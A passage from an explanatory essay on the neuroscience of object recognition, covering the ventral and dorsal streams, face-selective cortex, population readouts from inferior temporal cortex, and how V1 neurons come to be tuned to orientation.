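In 1992, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed a different division, in which the ventral stream serves perception and the dorsal stream guides action. Much of their evidence came from a patient known as D.F., whose case is reviewed in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014). In 1988, aged 34, she suffered carbon monoxide poisoning and lost the ability to recognise objects by their shape. She can't tell a square block from a rectangular one, or show a block's width with her finger and thumb. Yet when she reaches out to pick the block up, her hand opens to suit its width before she touches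 it. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes another test, in which she could not report the angle of a slot but had no difficulty putting a card through it. Her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position.

D.F. has damage on both sides of her ventral stream, in a region important for recognising objects. But she also has parietal damage, and her grasping is slightly worse than other people's. Thomas Schenk suggested that she relies on touch to correct for poor vision. When he used a mirror to show her a block where there was nothing to feel, her grip no longer varied with the block's width. Whitwell and colleagues reply that closing a hand on empty space is pretending to grasp, which requires a conscious impression of the object's shape that D.F. did not have. They point out that healthy people also grasp differently when there is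 nothing to touch.

That reply is reasonable, but much of the evidence comes from one person. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* counted more than 45 published studies of her. The dispute is mainly about how normal her grasping is, and therefore what the dorsal stream does. Her inability to recognise shapes is not in doubt, and it is consistent with the effects of the lesions in monkeys.

More recently, researchers have questioned whether recognition depends on the ventral stream alone. In *Causal evidence for dorsal stream involvement in object shape recognition*, Bertacco, Saviola and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses before testing 32 healthy people. They applied pairs of magnetic pulses through the scalp, first over V1 and 9 milliseconds later over the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. Repeating this many times should strengthen the connection between the two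 areas. Afterwards, participants improved more at telling objects' overall shapes apart than they did after a control session with simultaneous pulses. The researchers had also predicted a larger improvement for overall shape than for local details, but their planned analysis did not confirm this, so a general boost to attention could explain the result.

Brain imaging gives the idea some independent support. In *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain*, simple geometric figures produced less ventral activity and more dorsal activity than other kinds of picture did. Some researchers now propose that the intraparietal sulcus works out an object's overall shape and sends this information to the ventral stream. If so, the mechanism of recognition includes the intraparietal sulcus as well as the chain from V1 to IT. Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *STSBENCH*, call the circuits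 of the visual system "quasi-separable", which fits the evidence better than two completely separate pathways.

### Putting the areas in order

In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen assembled what anatomists had learned about the macaque's visual cortex. They listed 32 visual areas and more than 300 connections between them, about a third of the 992 possible when each direction is counted separately. Most of the connections run both ways, so a list of them would not be enough to determine the order of the areas.

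Researchers can work out the order of the visual areas from the layers where their connections start and end. The cortex has six layers, and fibres that carry signals forward link different layers from those that carry signals back. According to *Visual cortical areas of the mouse*, forward connections in primates start mostly in layer 3, with some from layer 5, and end in layer 4. Feedback connections start mainly in layer 6, with some from layers 2 and 3, and avoid layer 4. So V2 ranks above V1 if fibres from V1 end in layer 4 of V2 and the fibres V2 sends back avoid layer 4 of V1. Felleman and Van Essen used this kind of reasoning to arrange the visual areas in a hierarchy of processing stages.

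Their diagram ranks areas only by the direction of the connections between them. *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks* notes that many viewers misread it, taking an area's height to be the number of synapses between it and the eye and expecting receptive fields to grow steadily larger towards the top.

Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, made the ranking more precise. They injected tracers, which travel back along fibres to the cells the fibres come from, and calculated the percentage of those cells in the upper layers. This percentage measures how far apart two areas are in the hierarchy, and it revealed previously unsuspected relations between areas.

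In the four areas of the ventral stream, an area's position in the chain corresponds to how much of the visual field each neuron covers and when it responds. In Kar and DiCarlo's typical values, receptive fields grow tenfold from V1 to IT and the response delay nearly doubles. When a face fills the central 10 degrees, a V1 neuron receives only a fragment of it, perhaps the corner of an eye, while an IT neuron can respond to the whole face. The delays mark only when each area starts to respond. V1 is still responding when IT starts, which leaves time for feedback to affect V1.

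The human brain shows a similar progression over much shorter distances. Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, recorded from electrodes that surgeons had placed in epilepsy patients to find the source of their seizures. Along the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe, face-selective sites responded about 33 milliseconds later in the middle section than at the back. Sites further forward responded another 13 milliseconds after that.

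### Areas that respond to faces

The finest divisions at this scale are patches within an area. In the early 1970s, Charles Gross and his colleagues could not find a light that excited a cell in a macaque's IT, but the cell responded when someone waved a hand in front of the screen. In 1981 they published a full account of a neuron selective for faces. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues used brain imaging to identify a region of the human fusiform gyrus that responds more to faces than to other objects. In 2006 Doris Tsao and her colleagues reported that nearly all the cells they recorded in one such patch of a monkey's cortex preferred faces.

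Such regions are small and not exclusively for faces. Schrouff and colleagues recorded from 357 sites in the temporal cortex of eight patients. More than half the sites responded to some kind of picture, but only 48 responded more to human faces than to anything else. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* describes recordings from 78 units, each a single cell or a small group, in five patients. Every patient had units that responded to places as well as units that responded to faces.

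A region can respond strongly to faces without helping anyone see them. *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, by Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, tested whether this region affects face perception by passing small currents through electrodes in ten patients, at 26 sites on the right and 30 on the left. All five patients with electrodes on the right reported that a real person's face changed as they looked at it. "You just turned into somebody else," one told the doctor. Stimulation on the left never changed a face, even at the 12 face-selective sites. Patients instead saw sparkles or moving lights, or nothing unusual.

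Schrouff and colleagues stimulated 52 sites in patients' fusiform gyrus. Stimulation at nine of them, all in the posterior part of the gyrus, made faces look distorted. Six of the nine were face-selective, and the other three were right next to face-selective sites, to which the current had probably spread. All but one of the patients who saw distortions had electrodes on the right, and the exception was left-handed. Stimulating another 18 face-selective sites had no effect. Some of these may contribute to something other than how a face looks, such as linking it to a name. The difference between the posterior and middle sections was only just statistically significant, and the researchers stimulated few sites further forward.

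A face can look odd and still be recognisable, so these reports leave open whether the region is needed to identify people. In *Intracerebral electrical stimulation of the face-selective right lateral fusiform gyrus*, Volfart, Rossion and colleagues (2023) asked one patient, CJ, to point to the famous face among three. At three neighbouring pairs of contacts in the right fusiform gyrus, she was correct on all 52 trials without current and on 8 of 19 with it. She said the faces all looked the same. At two of the pairs, she was also asked to match photographs of the same famous person. She was correct on all 21 trials without current and on none of the 9 with it. She could still pick out famous written names easily. She could also name most famous faces shown singly, though more slowly.

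This is strong evidence, though from one person, that normal activity in that region matters for telling faces apart. It doesn't show that the region does this alone. Volfart and colleagues cite a review of 44 patients who had lost the ability to recognise faces after brain damage. The region was intact in 15 of them. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes another patient, who briefly could not tell unfamiliar faces apart when current reached a site further back, in the occipital lobe. The current's effects can also spread along connections. In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, a study of one patient, stimulating one face-selective region reduced the response to faces in others, including some on the opposite side of the brain. As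 with Ferrier's cuts, the impairment may therefore come from effects away from the site of the intervention.

### What does each area do?

Identifying pathways and cortical areas explains why a stroke in one place leaves a person unable to see motion, and why damage in another leaves someone able to see a cup but unable to recognise it. It also shows the order in which signals reach the areas. For the most part, it doesn't explain what operation each area performs.

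Richard Gregory warned in 1968 that if removing a transistor makes a radio hum, it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor's job was to suppress hums. Likewise, CJ confused faces when current disturbed her fusiform gyrus, but describing the region's job as "telling faces apart" identifies only the task that failed, not what the region does to its input to make that task possible.

Recording what a region responds to only partly explains how it works. Zeki found cells in V4 that prefer particular colours. Kar and DiCarlo emphasise V4's response to curved contours, and Trepka and colleagues mention both shape and colour. These descriptions are compatible, because what researchers find depends partly on what they show the animal. But a list of preferred stimuli does not explain how V4 changes the signals it gets from V2 into those it sends to IT. Bechtel accepts in his lecture that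 the map of areas does not show how to build a system that sees, and that many areas on it have no known operation. The map is still what Machamer and colleagues call a sketch.

Some critics doubt that areas have fixed operations. Guy Van Orden and Kenneth Paap argued in 1997 that every component of a system contributes to everything the system does. Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, takes the objection seriously. He contrasts the brain with what the economist Herbert Simon called a nearly decomposable system. Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms, where each room soon settles at its own temperature and heat passes only slowly to the others. If visual areas were like these rooms, researchers could study each one more or less alone.

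Visual areas are much less insulated. As many connections run backwards through the visual system as forwards. In 2004 Olaf Sporns and Jonathan Zwi analysed Felleman and Van Essen's data and found that the areas form a small-world network. An area's neighbours tend to be connected to one another, so groups of areas can specialise, but only a few steps separate any two areas, so each can be influenced by distant ones. For instance, the rhythm of cells in the thalamus differs between waking and drowsiness and alters how MT processes motion. Bechtel concludes that "MT detects motion" is a good first approximation, which researchers then have to correct by finding out how activity elsewhere changes what MT does.

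That seems the right response to Van Orden and Paap. If every part contributed to everything, it would be hard to explain why applying current to the right fusiform gyrus changes how faces look, while applying it to the left produces sparkles. But an operation measured in one situation may differ in another. The definition of core object recognition limits this problem by covering only the period before the eyes move, with attention roughly constant. An account of what V4 does during those 200 milliseconds could be correct and still not describe what V4 does when someone searches a crowd for a friend.

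## How do populations of neurons make an object's identity available?

Populations of neurons perform the operations that a map of the visual areas does not show. One neuron is not enough to identify an object. DiCarlo and colleagues describe a typical cell in IT that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, with no obvious sign of which features triggered it. Its firing rules out some objects but leaves many others possible, while hundreds of cells with different preferences can together identify the object. Explanations at this level appeal to a population code, the joint activity of many cells.

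### Points, surfaces and flat boundaries

When two neurons respond to an image, their spike counts give a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. Each additional neuron adds an axis, and the mathematics stays the same even beyond three axes, when the graph can no longer be drawn. About a million cells carry signals out of the retina, so DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, treat each glimpse as one point in a space of a million dimensions.

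If a face turns slightly, the point representing the neurons' response to it moves slightly. The points for all the images the face could cast therefore form a continuous surface, the face's manifold. This surface has few dimensions, however many neurons there are. If the head can only turn left or right and tilt up or down, two numbers specify its pose, so the manifold is two-dimensional.

To recognise the face, the brain has to distinguish points on the face's manifold from points on the manifolds of other objects. The simplest way to separate them is with a flat boundary, which is a line for two neurons, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. A single downstream neuron could apply such a boundary through what researchers call a linear readout. Each of its synapses multiplies the incoming signal by a weight, and the neuron adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold.

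Whether a flat boundary is enough depends on how the neurons respond. In the invented example below, neurons A and B belong to an early stage and C and D to a later one. C's spike count is the absolute difference between A's and B's, and D's spike count equals A's.

| Image | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup facing left | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cup facing right | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Dog facing left | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
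| Dog facing right | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

At the early stage, no straight line separates the two cups from the two dogs, because both pairs have the same midpoint, (5, 5). If a line did separate them, each pair's midpoint would be on the same side as the pair, so (5, 5) would have to be on both sides at once. At the later stage the task is easy, because more than three spikes from C means "dog".

This works only because C ignores which of its inputs is larger. At least one step has to be nonlinear, because if C and D were weighted sums of A and B, the two halfway points would still coincide and no line would separate the objects.

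DiCarlo and Cox call this kind of change "untangling". They compare the manifolds in the retina to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never merge, so the retina's signals already contain enough information to tell the objects apart, but no flat boundary can separate the sheets. Later areas can't add information about the image, so they can only put the existing information into a more convenient form.

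DiCarlo and Cox illustrated the idea with computer-generated images of two faces, Joe and Sam, which varied in pose, position, size and lighting. The two faces' manifolds were tangled in the raw pixels and in the responses of 500 simulated V1 neurons, but were cleanly separated in the responses of 500 simulated IT neurons. DiCarlo and Cox had assigned these IT neurons broad preferences like those found in recordings, because nobody knew how to compute such responses from real images. The simulation therefore shows what IT's responses would achieve but does not explain how the brain produces them.

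The simulated neurons tolerated only limited changes in the view, yet together they separated Joe from Sam and preserved information about pose, much as D in the example still shows which way the object faces. Textbooks describe an ideal IT neuron that responds to its object in the same way at any position, size or angle. A population of such neurons would shrink each manifold to a point, which would preserve the object's identity but lose everything else about the view. Real IT neurons are closer to the simulated ones than to this ideal. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, the most selective IT neurons are the least tolerant of changes in position and size.

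Keeping details about pose and background may even help recognition. *A picture is worth more than one word* (eLife, 2024) describes Lindsey and Issa's analysis of 12 sets of brain data from monkeys and humans. In monkey neurons, object identification got worse when information about pose and background was not kept properly separate.

### Reading identity out of IT

Recordings from real IT neurons had already shown that a linear readout can work. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) showed 77 greyscale pictures to two monkeys that only had to keep their eyes still. The pictures came from eight categories, including human faces, foods and vehicles. The researchers recorded from more than 300 sites in IT, mostly picking up the combined spikes of several neighbouring cells. For each category, they trained a computer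 classifier, which learned a set of weights from some of the responses. They then tested the classifiers on responses to other presentations and took the category with the highest weighted total as the answer.

With 256 sites, classifiers identified the right category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. Classifiers trained to identify individual objects among all 77 were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent by chance. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the number of sites, which suggests that the information is spread over many cells. The information is also available quickly. Spikes from a single 12.5-millisecond window, starting about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared, were enough to identify the category correctly 70 per cent of the time, although an average site fired only 0.18 spikes in that window.

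In a harder test, of invariance, Hung and colleagues trained classifiers on objects at one size and position and tested them at others. Accuracy dropped by less than 10 per cent. A classifier reading V1 could also tell the original pictures apart, but it would not carry over to new positions in this way. More complicated classifiers did hardly better than linear ones on the IT data, so the success was due to the format of IT's responses rather than the complexity of the classifier. The analysis is weaker because the researchers recorded the sites one after another and combined them as if they were independent, whereas neurons that fire together may share some of their random variation.

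A readout can be accurate without resembling the way people see. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) tested whether readouts are less accurate on the same tasks that people find difficult. They made 5,760 images from 64 three-dimensional models, varying position, size and pose and adding unrelated backgrounds. They showed 104 people images for 100 milliseconds each and had them choose from eight answers. The 64 tests included telling cars from other things, one car from another and one face from another, with different amounts of variation in the view.

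The score on each test was d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which takes account of both correct detections and false alarms:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing, a d′ of 2 means about 84 per cent correct on a task where guessing gives 50 per cent, and a d′ of 5 is nearly perfect. People's average d′ was 3.46 for broad categories, 1.49 for individual cars and 0.50 for individual faces.

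Majaj and colleagues then recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two monkeys viewed the same images. They ranked the 64 tests by difficulty for each readout and compared the rankings with people's. One person's ranking typically correlates at about 0.93 with the whole group's. With about 100 IT sites, a linear readout of average firing rates from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared matched the group's ranking as well as another person's would. No readout of V4, simulated V1 or raw pixels matched it that well. Adding more V4 sites did not help, because the V4 readout did better than people on some tests where the view hardly changed and worse on tests where it changed a lot.

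The readout of 128 IT sites matched the pattern of human accuracy across tests but was less accurate overall. Majaj and colleagues estimated that about 60,000 single neurons would match overall human accuracy too. This figure is rough because they extrapolated to 529 sites, doubled that number because a site picks up more than one cell, and multiplied by 60 because they had averaged each site's responses over many showings of an image. The comparison also depends on monkeys and people finding the same tests hard, and the readout predicts the average score on each test, not the answer to each image.

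### Is the information used?

A successful linear readout proves that one further neuron could extract information about identity from IT's responses, but not that any neuron does. In the experiment by Hung and colleagues, a computer learned the weights from labelled examples, and the monkeys had no reason to identify anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

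A linear readout can fail even when a population of neurons carries the information needed to identify an object. It fails on the retina's signals, which contain all the visual information the brain will get about the image. Similarly, a readout of V4 doesn't match people's performance, but recognition may still depend on V4. The mismatch suggests that the final choice doesn't come directly from V4's responses.

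Majaj and colleagues have better evidence about whether the brain uses this information, because their readout had to reproduce people's difficulties as well as their successes. In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) combined the same kind of readout with a model of how experience changes single IT neurons to predict how learning would change people's recognition. Still, a readout from another area could match people's performance similarly well if it had difficulty with the same tests. Damage to IT impairs recognition, which shows that IT matters but not that the brain computes this particular weighted sum. Altering chosen IT neurons would better test this, by showing whether the readout's weights predict the resulting mistakes. Majaj and colleagues suggest using experiments of this kind to refine their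 account.

### Images that take longer

The speed of the IT response seemed to favour a feedforward account, in which signals pass once from V1 to IT. DiCarlo and Cox argued that useful IT spikes arrive too early for signals to have travelled from IT back to V1 and up again. They did not rule out faster feedback within an area or between neighbouring areas. By 2012, DiCarlo and colleagues had adopted a "largely feedforward" process as their working hypothesis for core object recognition.

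Some connections in the ventral stream run back to earlier areas, and others link cells within an area. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* therefore describes the stream as highly recurrent, meaning that activity can return to cells that have already responded.

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for the effects of recurrence using images that are difficult for feedforward networks but not for primates. They measured when a linear readout of inferior temporal (IT) cortex became as accurate as the monkeys' answers. Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*, give typical times of 90 to 120 milliseconds for some images and 150 to 180 for others. Feedforward deep networks explained about half of the variation in IT's responses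 between images at the start of the response, but less than a fifth at 150 to 200 milliseconds, when object identity emerged for many of the difficult images.

This timing fits recurrent processing but does not establish it, because the networks could fail on late responses for other reasons. Researchers got stronger evidence by implanting electrodes in monkeys' IT and using a drug to temporarily shut down the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that sends signals back to IT. Dunnhofer and colleagues report that the early part of IT's response stayed much the same while the late part weakened. The readout did almost as well as before on images that IT resolves early, but considerably worse on those it resolves late.

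The mechanism of core object recognition therefore includes an area outside the ventral stream when images are difficult, although the chain from V1 to IT may be nearly enough for easy ones. The experiment does not show what the prefrontal signals contribute. They might, for example, carry an expectation about the object or keep IT active for longer.

### A code that changes during the response

The readouts so far either average the response over a period or treat each moment separately, so they miss any information carried by the order of events. Early work by Sugase and others, cited by Dunnhofer and colleagues, suggested that the order may carry information. IT's first activity distinguished faces from other things, and its later activity distinguished one face from another.

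Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, recorded from V1, V4 and IT at the same time while two monkeys looked at 1,000 natural images from 100 categories. Their main analyses used local field potentials, slow voltage changes that reflect many cells near an electrode. In two periods, V4's activity helped to predict IT's later activity beyond what IT's own recent activity could predict. V4's activity at 46 milliseconds helped to predict IT's at 74, and V4's at about 80 helped to predict IT's at about 120. The first set of predictions resembled the early layers of an artificial network trained to classify images, which respond to simple features. The second resembled its later layers, which are closer to categories. Most earlier studies would have treated both periods as part of a single forward sweep.

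Anthes and colleagues then tried to decode the category, which guessing would get right 1 per cent of the time. A linear readout of IT's average activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds was right 24.6 per cent of the time. A small recurrent network that received the activity as a sequence of 20 steps reached 42.5 per cent. The same network scored 25.4 per cent when given the average, so its extra complexity does not explain the improvement. The sequence did cover a longer stretch of the response, from 50 to 240 milliseconds. But when the researchers scrambled the order of the steps during training, accuracy fell to 30 per cent, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the order.

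Majaj and colleagues, however, found that dividing the response into finer time steps made their readout no better at predicting human performance. This is compatible with Anthes and colleagues' result, which concerns how much information the response contains, not how well a readout matches behaviour. The sequence may contain information that the brain never uses, or eight-way choices may be too easy to reveal a need for it. Anthes and colleagues did not intervene on the sequence, so their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

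### Does "untangling" explain recognition?

There is a good case that the idea of untangling only redescribes object recognition. Saying that IT has untangled cups from dogs means that a linear readout of IT can tell them apart, and we already knew that the animal could. DiCarlo and Cox themselves call their perspective "partly a restatement of the problem", and they wrote that nobody yet knew how the ventral stream untangles manifolds.

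The untangling idea could have been wrong. The ventral stream might have left identity tangled for an elaborate process elsewhere to sort out, or V4 might have matched human performance as well as IT does. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, uses untangling as an example of an explanation that describes the steps of a process without being a quantitative model. Such a description can still yield predictions, for instance that identity should become easier to read out from one area to the next. It also means that researchers no longer have to find single neurons that respond selectively to a cup from every angle. They only need to find neurons that each tolerate some changes in the image and together make object identities separable.

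Untangling therefore explains fairly well how IT's responses can produce a choice. A simple sum of those responses and a threshold are enough, and they reproduce the pattern of difficulty across tests. Untangling doesn't explain the earlier step, from the retina's signals to IT's responses, which Majaj and colleagues say their study "sidesteps". In the example of the cup and the dog, the improvement occurs because C responds to the difference between A and B. Calling the later stage untangled only describes the result, which neurons wired in some other way might also have achieved.

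DiCarlo and Cox suggested some operations that might separate the manifolds. The visual system spreads the retina's signals over about a hundred times as many neurons in V1, which gives the manifolds more room. At each stage, neurons may become tuned to the patterns that occur most often in the world. The brain may also learn from timing, since two images that arrive in quick succession usually show the same object. All of these operations depend on what individual neurons do with their inputs, and the best-understood example is how V1 cells respond to edges.

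## How does a neuron come to respond to an edge?

Many neurons in V1 fire strongly when a bar or edge at a particular angle crosses their part of the visual field, and hardly at all when it is at another angle. This property is called orientation selectivity. In cats, the cells that carry signals to V1 from the lateral geniculate nucleus, in the thalamus, respond about equally well to a bar at any angle, so the selectivity must arise between their spikes and those of the V1 cell. Researchers have looked for its origin in the wiring between the geniculate cells and the V1 cell, in the V1 cell's membrane, and in its dendrites.

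### Simple and complex cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered orientation selectivity by accident. In 1958 they were trying, without success, to excite cells in a cat's visual cortex with small spots, which work well on cells in the retina. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that after several hours with one cell they slid a black dot into their instrument, and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel later put it. The edge of the glass slide carrying the dot had cast a faint line that moved across the retina, and the cell was responding to that line rather than to the dot.

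In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel described 303 cortical cells from 40 anaesthetised cats and compared them with the thalamic cells that provide their input. A thalamic cell has a receptive field with a round centre and a surrounding ring. An ON-centre cell fires more when light falls on its centre and less when light falls on the ring, while an OFF-centre cell does the opposite.

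They called 233 of the cortical cells simple. A simple cell also has ON and OFF regions, but these lie side by side with straight boundaries, for example a narrow ON strip between two OFF flanks. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions. A map made with small spots of light therefore predicts the best stimulus, in this example a slit of light that just covers the strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly, and lighting the whole receptive field produced very little response.

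The other 70 cells, which Hubel and Wiesel called complex, were just as selective for angle but much less so for position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region 16 degrees wide. Another responded to a strip of black tape anywhere in its field, as long as the strip was horizontal. Hubel and Wiesel could not usefully map these cells with spots, so they had to try one shape after another. The division between the two groups is a little uncertain, because they studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and conceded that closer study might have shown some of these to be complex.

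### A row of inputs and a threshold

Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell receives excitatory synapses from thalamic cells whose ON centres lie in a row. A bar of light along the row covers all the centres, but a bar across it covers only one or two.

To illustrate how this could work, suppose a simple cell has five thalamic inputs in a vertical row. Each input raises the cell's voltage by 2 millivolts when the bar covers the centre of that input's receptive field, and the cell fires 5 spikes a second for every millivolt above a threshold of 8 millivolts.

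- A vertical bar covers five centres and adds 5 × 2 = 10 millivolts. The cell fires (10 − 8) × 5 = 10 spikes a second.
- A horizontal bar covers one centre and adds 2 millivolts. The cell stays silent.

The example leaves out the rings around the thalamic centres. In the full proposal, these rings help form the simple cell's OFF flanks, perhaps reinforced by OFF-centre cells. Uniform light has so little effect because of these flanks.

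Hubel and Wiesel proposed that, in a second step, several simple cells with the same preferred angle but slightly different positions excite one complex cell. If five of the vertical rows lie side by side, each connected to its own simple cell, a vertical bar on any row makes that row's simple cell fire, which excites the complex cell. A horizontal bar crosses one centre in every row, so each simple cell receives only 2 millivolts and none fires.

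Without the simple cells' thresholds, the complex cell could not distinguish the two bars. If all 25 thalamic cells were connected directly to it, either bar would cover five centres and add 10 millivolts. The threshold is an example of the nonlinear step that any untangling of objects requires. *An Exemplar Neural Mechanism* compares the simple cell to an AND gate, because it needs all its inputs together, and the complex cell to an OR gate, because it needs any one of them.

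Hubel and Wiesel noticed that a complex cell is in one sense less selective than the cells that provide its input, because it tolerates changes in position. They speculated that cells further along might combine the outputs of complex cells and so respond to a whole shape wherever it appeared, which would be a first step toward solving the invariance problem.

They had no direct evidence for any of this wiring. They wrote that it would be ideal to examine every input to a cortical cell in turn, but the techniques of the time seemed hopelessly inadequate. They called their diagrams "obviously tentative" and warned against taking them literally. They did find some encouragement in the anatomy. Cells with the same preferred angle sit together in columns that run through the depth of the cortex, so the simple cells that a complex cell would need are close by.

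### Testing the connections in cats

Decades later, researchers could record from a thalamic cell and a simple cell at the same time and work out whether the first connects to the second. Alonso, Usrey and Reid did this for 221 pairs in cats in *Rules of Connectivity between Geniculate Cells and Simple Cells*, extending a smaller 1995 study by two of them. The receptive fields overlapped in every pair, so the thalamic cell's fibre should have come within reach of the simple cell's dendrites.

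They detected connections by counting how often the simple cell fired just before and just after each thalamic spike. A sharp rise in firing 2 to 4 milliseconds after the spike indicates a direct synapse. A bar that excites both cells also makes them fire together, but the firing then rises and falls much more slowly. Of the 180 pairs with enough spikes to analyse, 61 showed the sharp rise.

Whether a pair was connected depended strongly on the two cells' receptive fields. Connections were common when an ON centre lay over an ON region, or an OFF centre over an OFF region, and rare when the signs differed. Even among pairs with matching signs, only 2 of 13 were connected when the thalamic centre lay more than half a strip's width to the side of the strip's peak. The connected centres were scattered about twice as widely along the strip as across it. The inputs therefore form a row, but a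 short one, because the strips averaged only two and a half times as long as they were wide.

These results show which thalamic cells connect to a simple cell, but not how much of its tuning comes from them, because it also receives signals from other cortical cells. Several experiments and simulations had suggested that the thalamic connections were too disorderly to account for the tuning, implying that it arises from interactions within the cortex. Ferster and colleagues tested this in *Orientation selectivity of thalamic input to simple cells of cat visual cortex* (1996) by cooling the cortex, which largely stops cortical cells from firing but leaves the synapses from the thalamus working. They recorded the voltage changes that visual stimuli produced inside simple cells and found almost the same tuning as before cooling. This is strong evidence that the thalamic input is already tuned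 when it arrives.

### A different arrangement in mice

Lien and Scanziani (2013), in *Tuned thalamic excitation is amplified by visual cortical circuits*, pointed out two gaps in the cooling experiment. It did not map the ON and OFF regions of the thalamic input, so it could not show why that input was tuned, and its recordings made without cooling mixed excitation with inhibition. They filled both gaps in mice, using light to silence the cortex. Some of the mice's inhibitory cells carried a light-sensitive channel, and blue light on the surface of the brain made these cells fire and suppress other cortical neurons. In 14 tested neurons, the light stopped all spiking for as long as it stayed on.

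The researchers then measured excitatory currents in cells in layer 4 of V1, where many of the thalamic fibres end. With the cortex silenced, about 36 per cent of the excitation from moving stripes remained. This remainder came from the thalamus, but it probably overestimates the thalamus's normal share because silencing the cortex makes thalamic cells more active.

The ON and OFF regions of the thalamic input to a mouse cell were nearly round and largely overlapped, rather than forming a row. Their peaks were about 5 degrees apart, and this small offset is enough to produce tuning. When drifting stripes are oriented at right angles to the line between the peaks, a light stripe can cover the ON region while a dark stripe covers the OFF region. Both regions then excite the cell at the same moment, so the current rises and falls sharply. If the stripes are parallel to that line, each stripe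 reaches both regions together. The regions then excite the cell alternately, and the current stays flatter.

The measurements fitted this account. The total charge entering a cell was almost the same at every angle, and only the size of the fluctuations varied with angle. Larger fluctuations can make the cell fire more, because high peaks cross its firing threshold while a flat current with the same total may not. In seven of eight cells, the positions of the ON and OFF peaks predicted the preferred angle of the thalamic input to within 30 degrees.

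The remaining excitation, from other cortical cells, had nearly the same preferred angle and arrived about 40 milliseconds later. Lien and Scanziani concluded that a main function of the cortical circuit is to amplify a signal that is already tuned. Li, Ibrahim and colleagues also silenced the mouse cortex and reached much the same conclusion in *Linear transformation of thalamocortical input by intracortical excitation* (2013). They further concluded that cortical input enlarges the area of the visual field to which a layer 4 cell responds.

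Some researchers still disagree about whether the thalamic cells are untuned. Vidyasagar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2015), in *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells*, recorded from single thalamic fibres in cats after silencing the cortex with drugs. They argue that slight orientation preferences in these fibres are the basis of the much stronger ones in cortical cells. In mice, Lien and Scanziani found little sign of this, though they recorded from only 11 thalamic units with the cortex silenced. Both explanations may be partly right, since a slight bias in the fibres could add to the effect of their arrangement.

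Cats and other carnivores, like primates, have an orderly map of preferred angles across V1, but rodents do not (Koch, Jin and colleagues, 2016, *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex*). Since mouse cells are still selective for angle, selectivity can't depend on having such a map. The map may still affect how a cell is tuned. In cats, Koch and colleagues found narrower tuning where neighbouring cells share a preferred angle than at the points where all the angles meet.

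Hubel and Wiesel had extended their work to monkeys by 1968 and found similar kinds of cell. But the most direct tests of the wiring come from cats and mice, while most of the evidence about object recognition comes from macaques. The cat is probably a better guide to the macaque than the mouse is, at least for the map.

### Why doesn't tuning widen as contrast rises?

When contrast (the difference in brightness between a bar and its background) rises, a simple cell in a cat's visual cortex fires more, but the range of bar angles it responds to hardly changes. The model with a row of inputs and a sharp threshold predicts that this range would widen.

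Suppose that in the earlier example each input adds 2 millivolts when the bar is faint and 4 when it is strong. A slightly tilted bar covers three centres, so a faint one adds 6 millivolts and produces no spikes, while a strong one adds 12 and makes the cell fire 20 times a second. The cell has become less selective only because the bar is easier to see.

One explanation is cross-orientation inhibition, in which cortical cells that prefer other angles inhibit the simple cell. In the example, the inhibition would have to subtract at least 4 millivolts from the response to the strong tilted bar to keep the cell silent. This explanation requires connections that Hubel and Wiesel's proposal did not include.

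The rival explanation starts from the fact that a neuron's voltage in a living brain is never steady. A bar that raises it by 6 millivolts on average leaves it below a threshold of 8, but random fluctuations will sometimes carry it over. The cell then fires occasionally even at low average voltages, and its firing rate climbs along a smooth, steepening curve. According to *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells*, this curve is close to a power law:

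R = β × V^α

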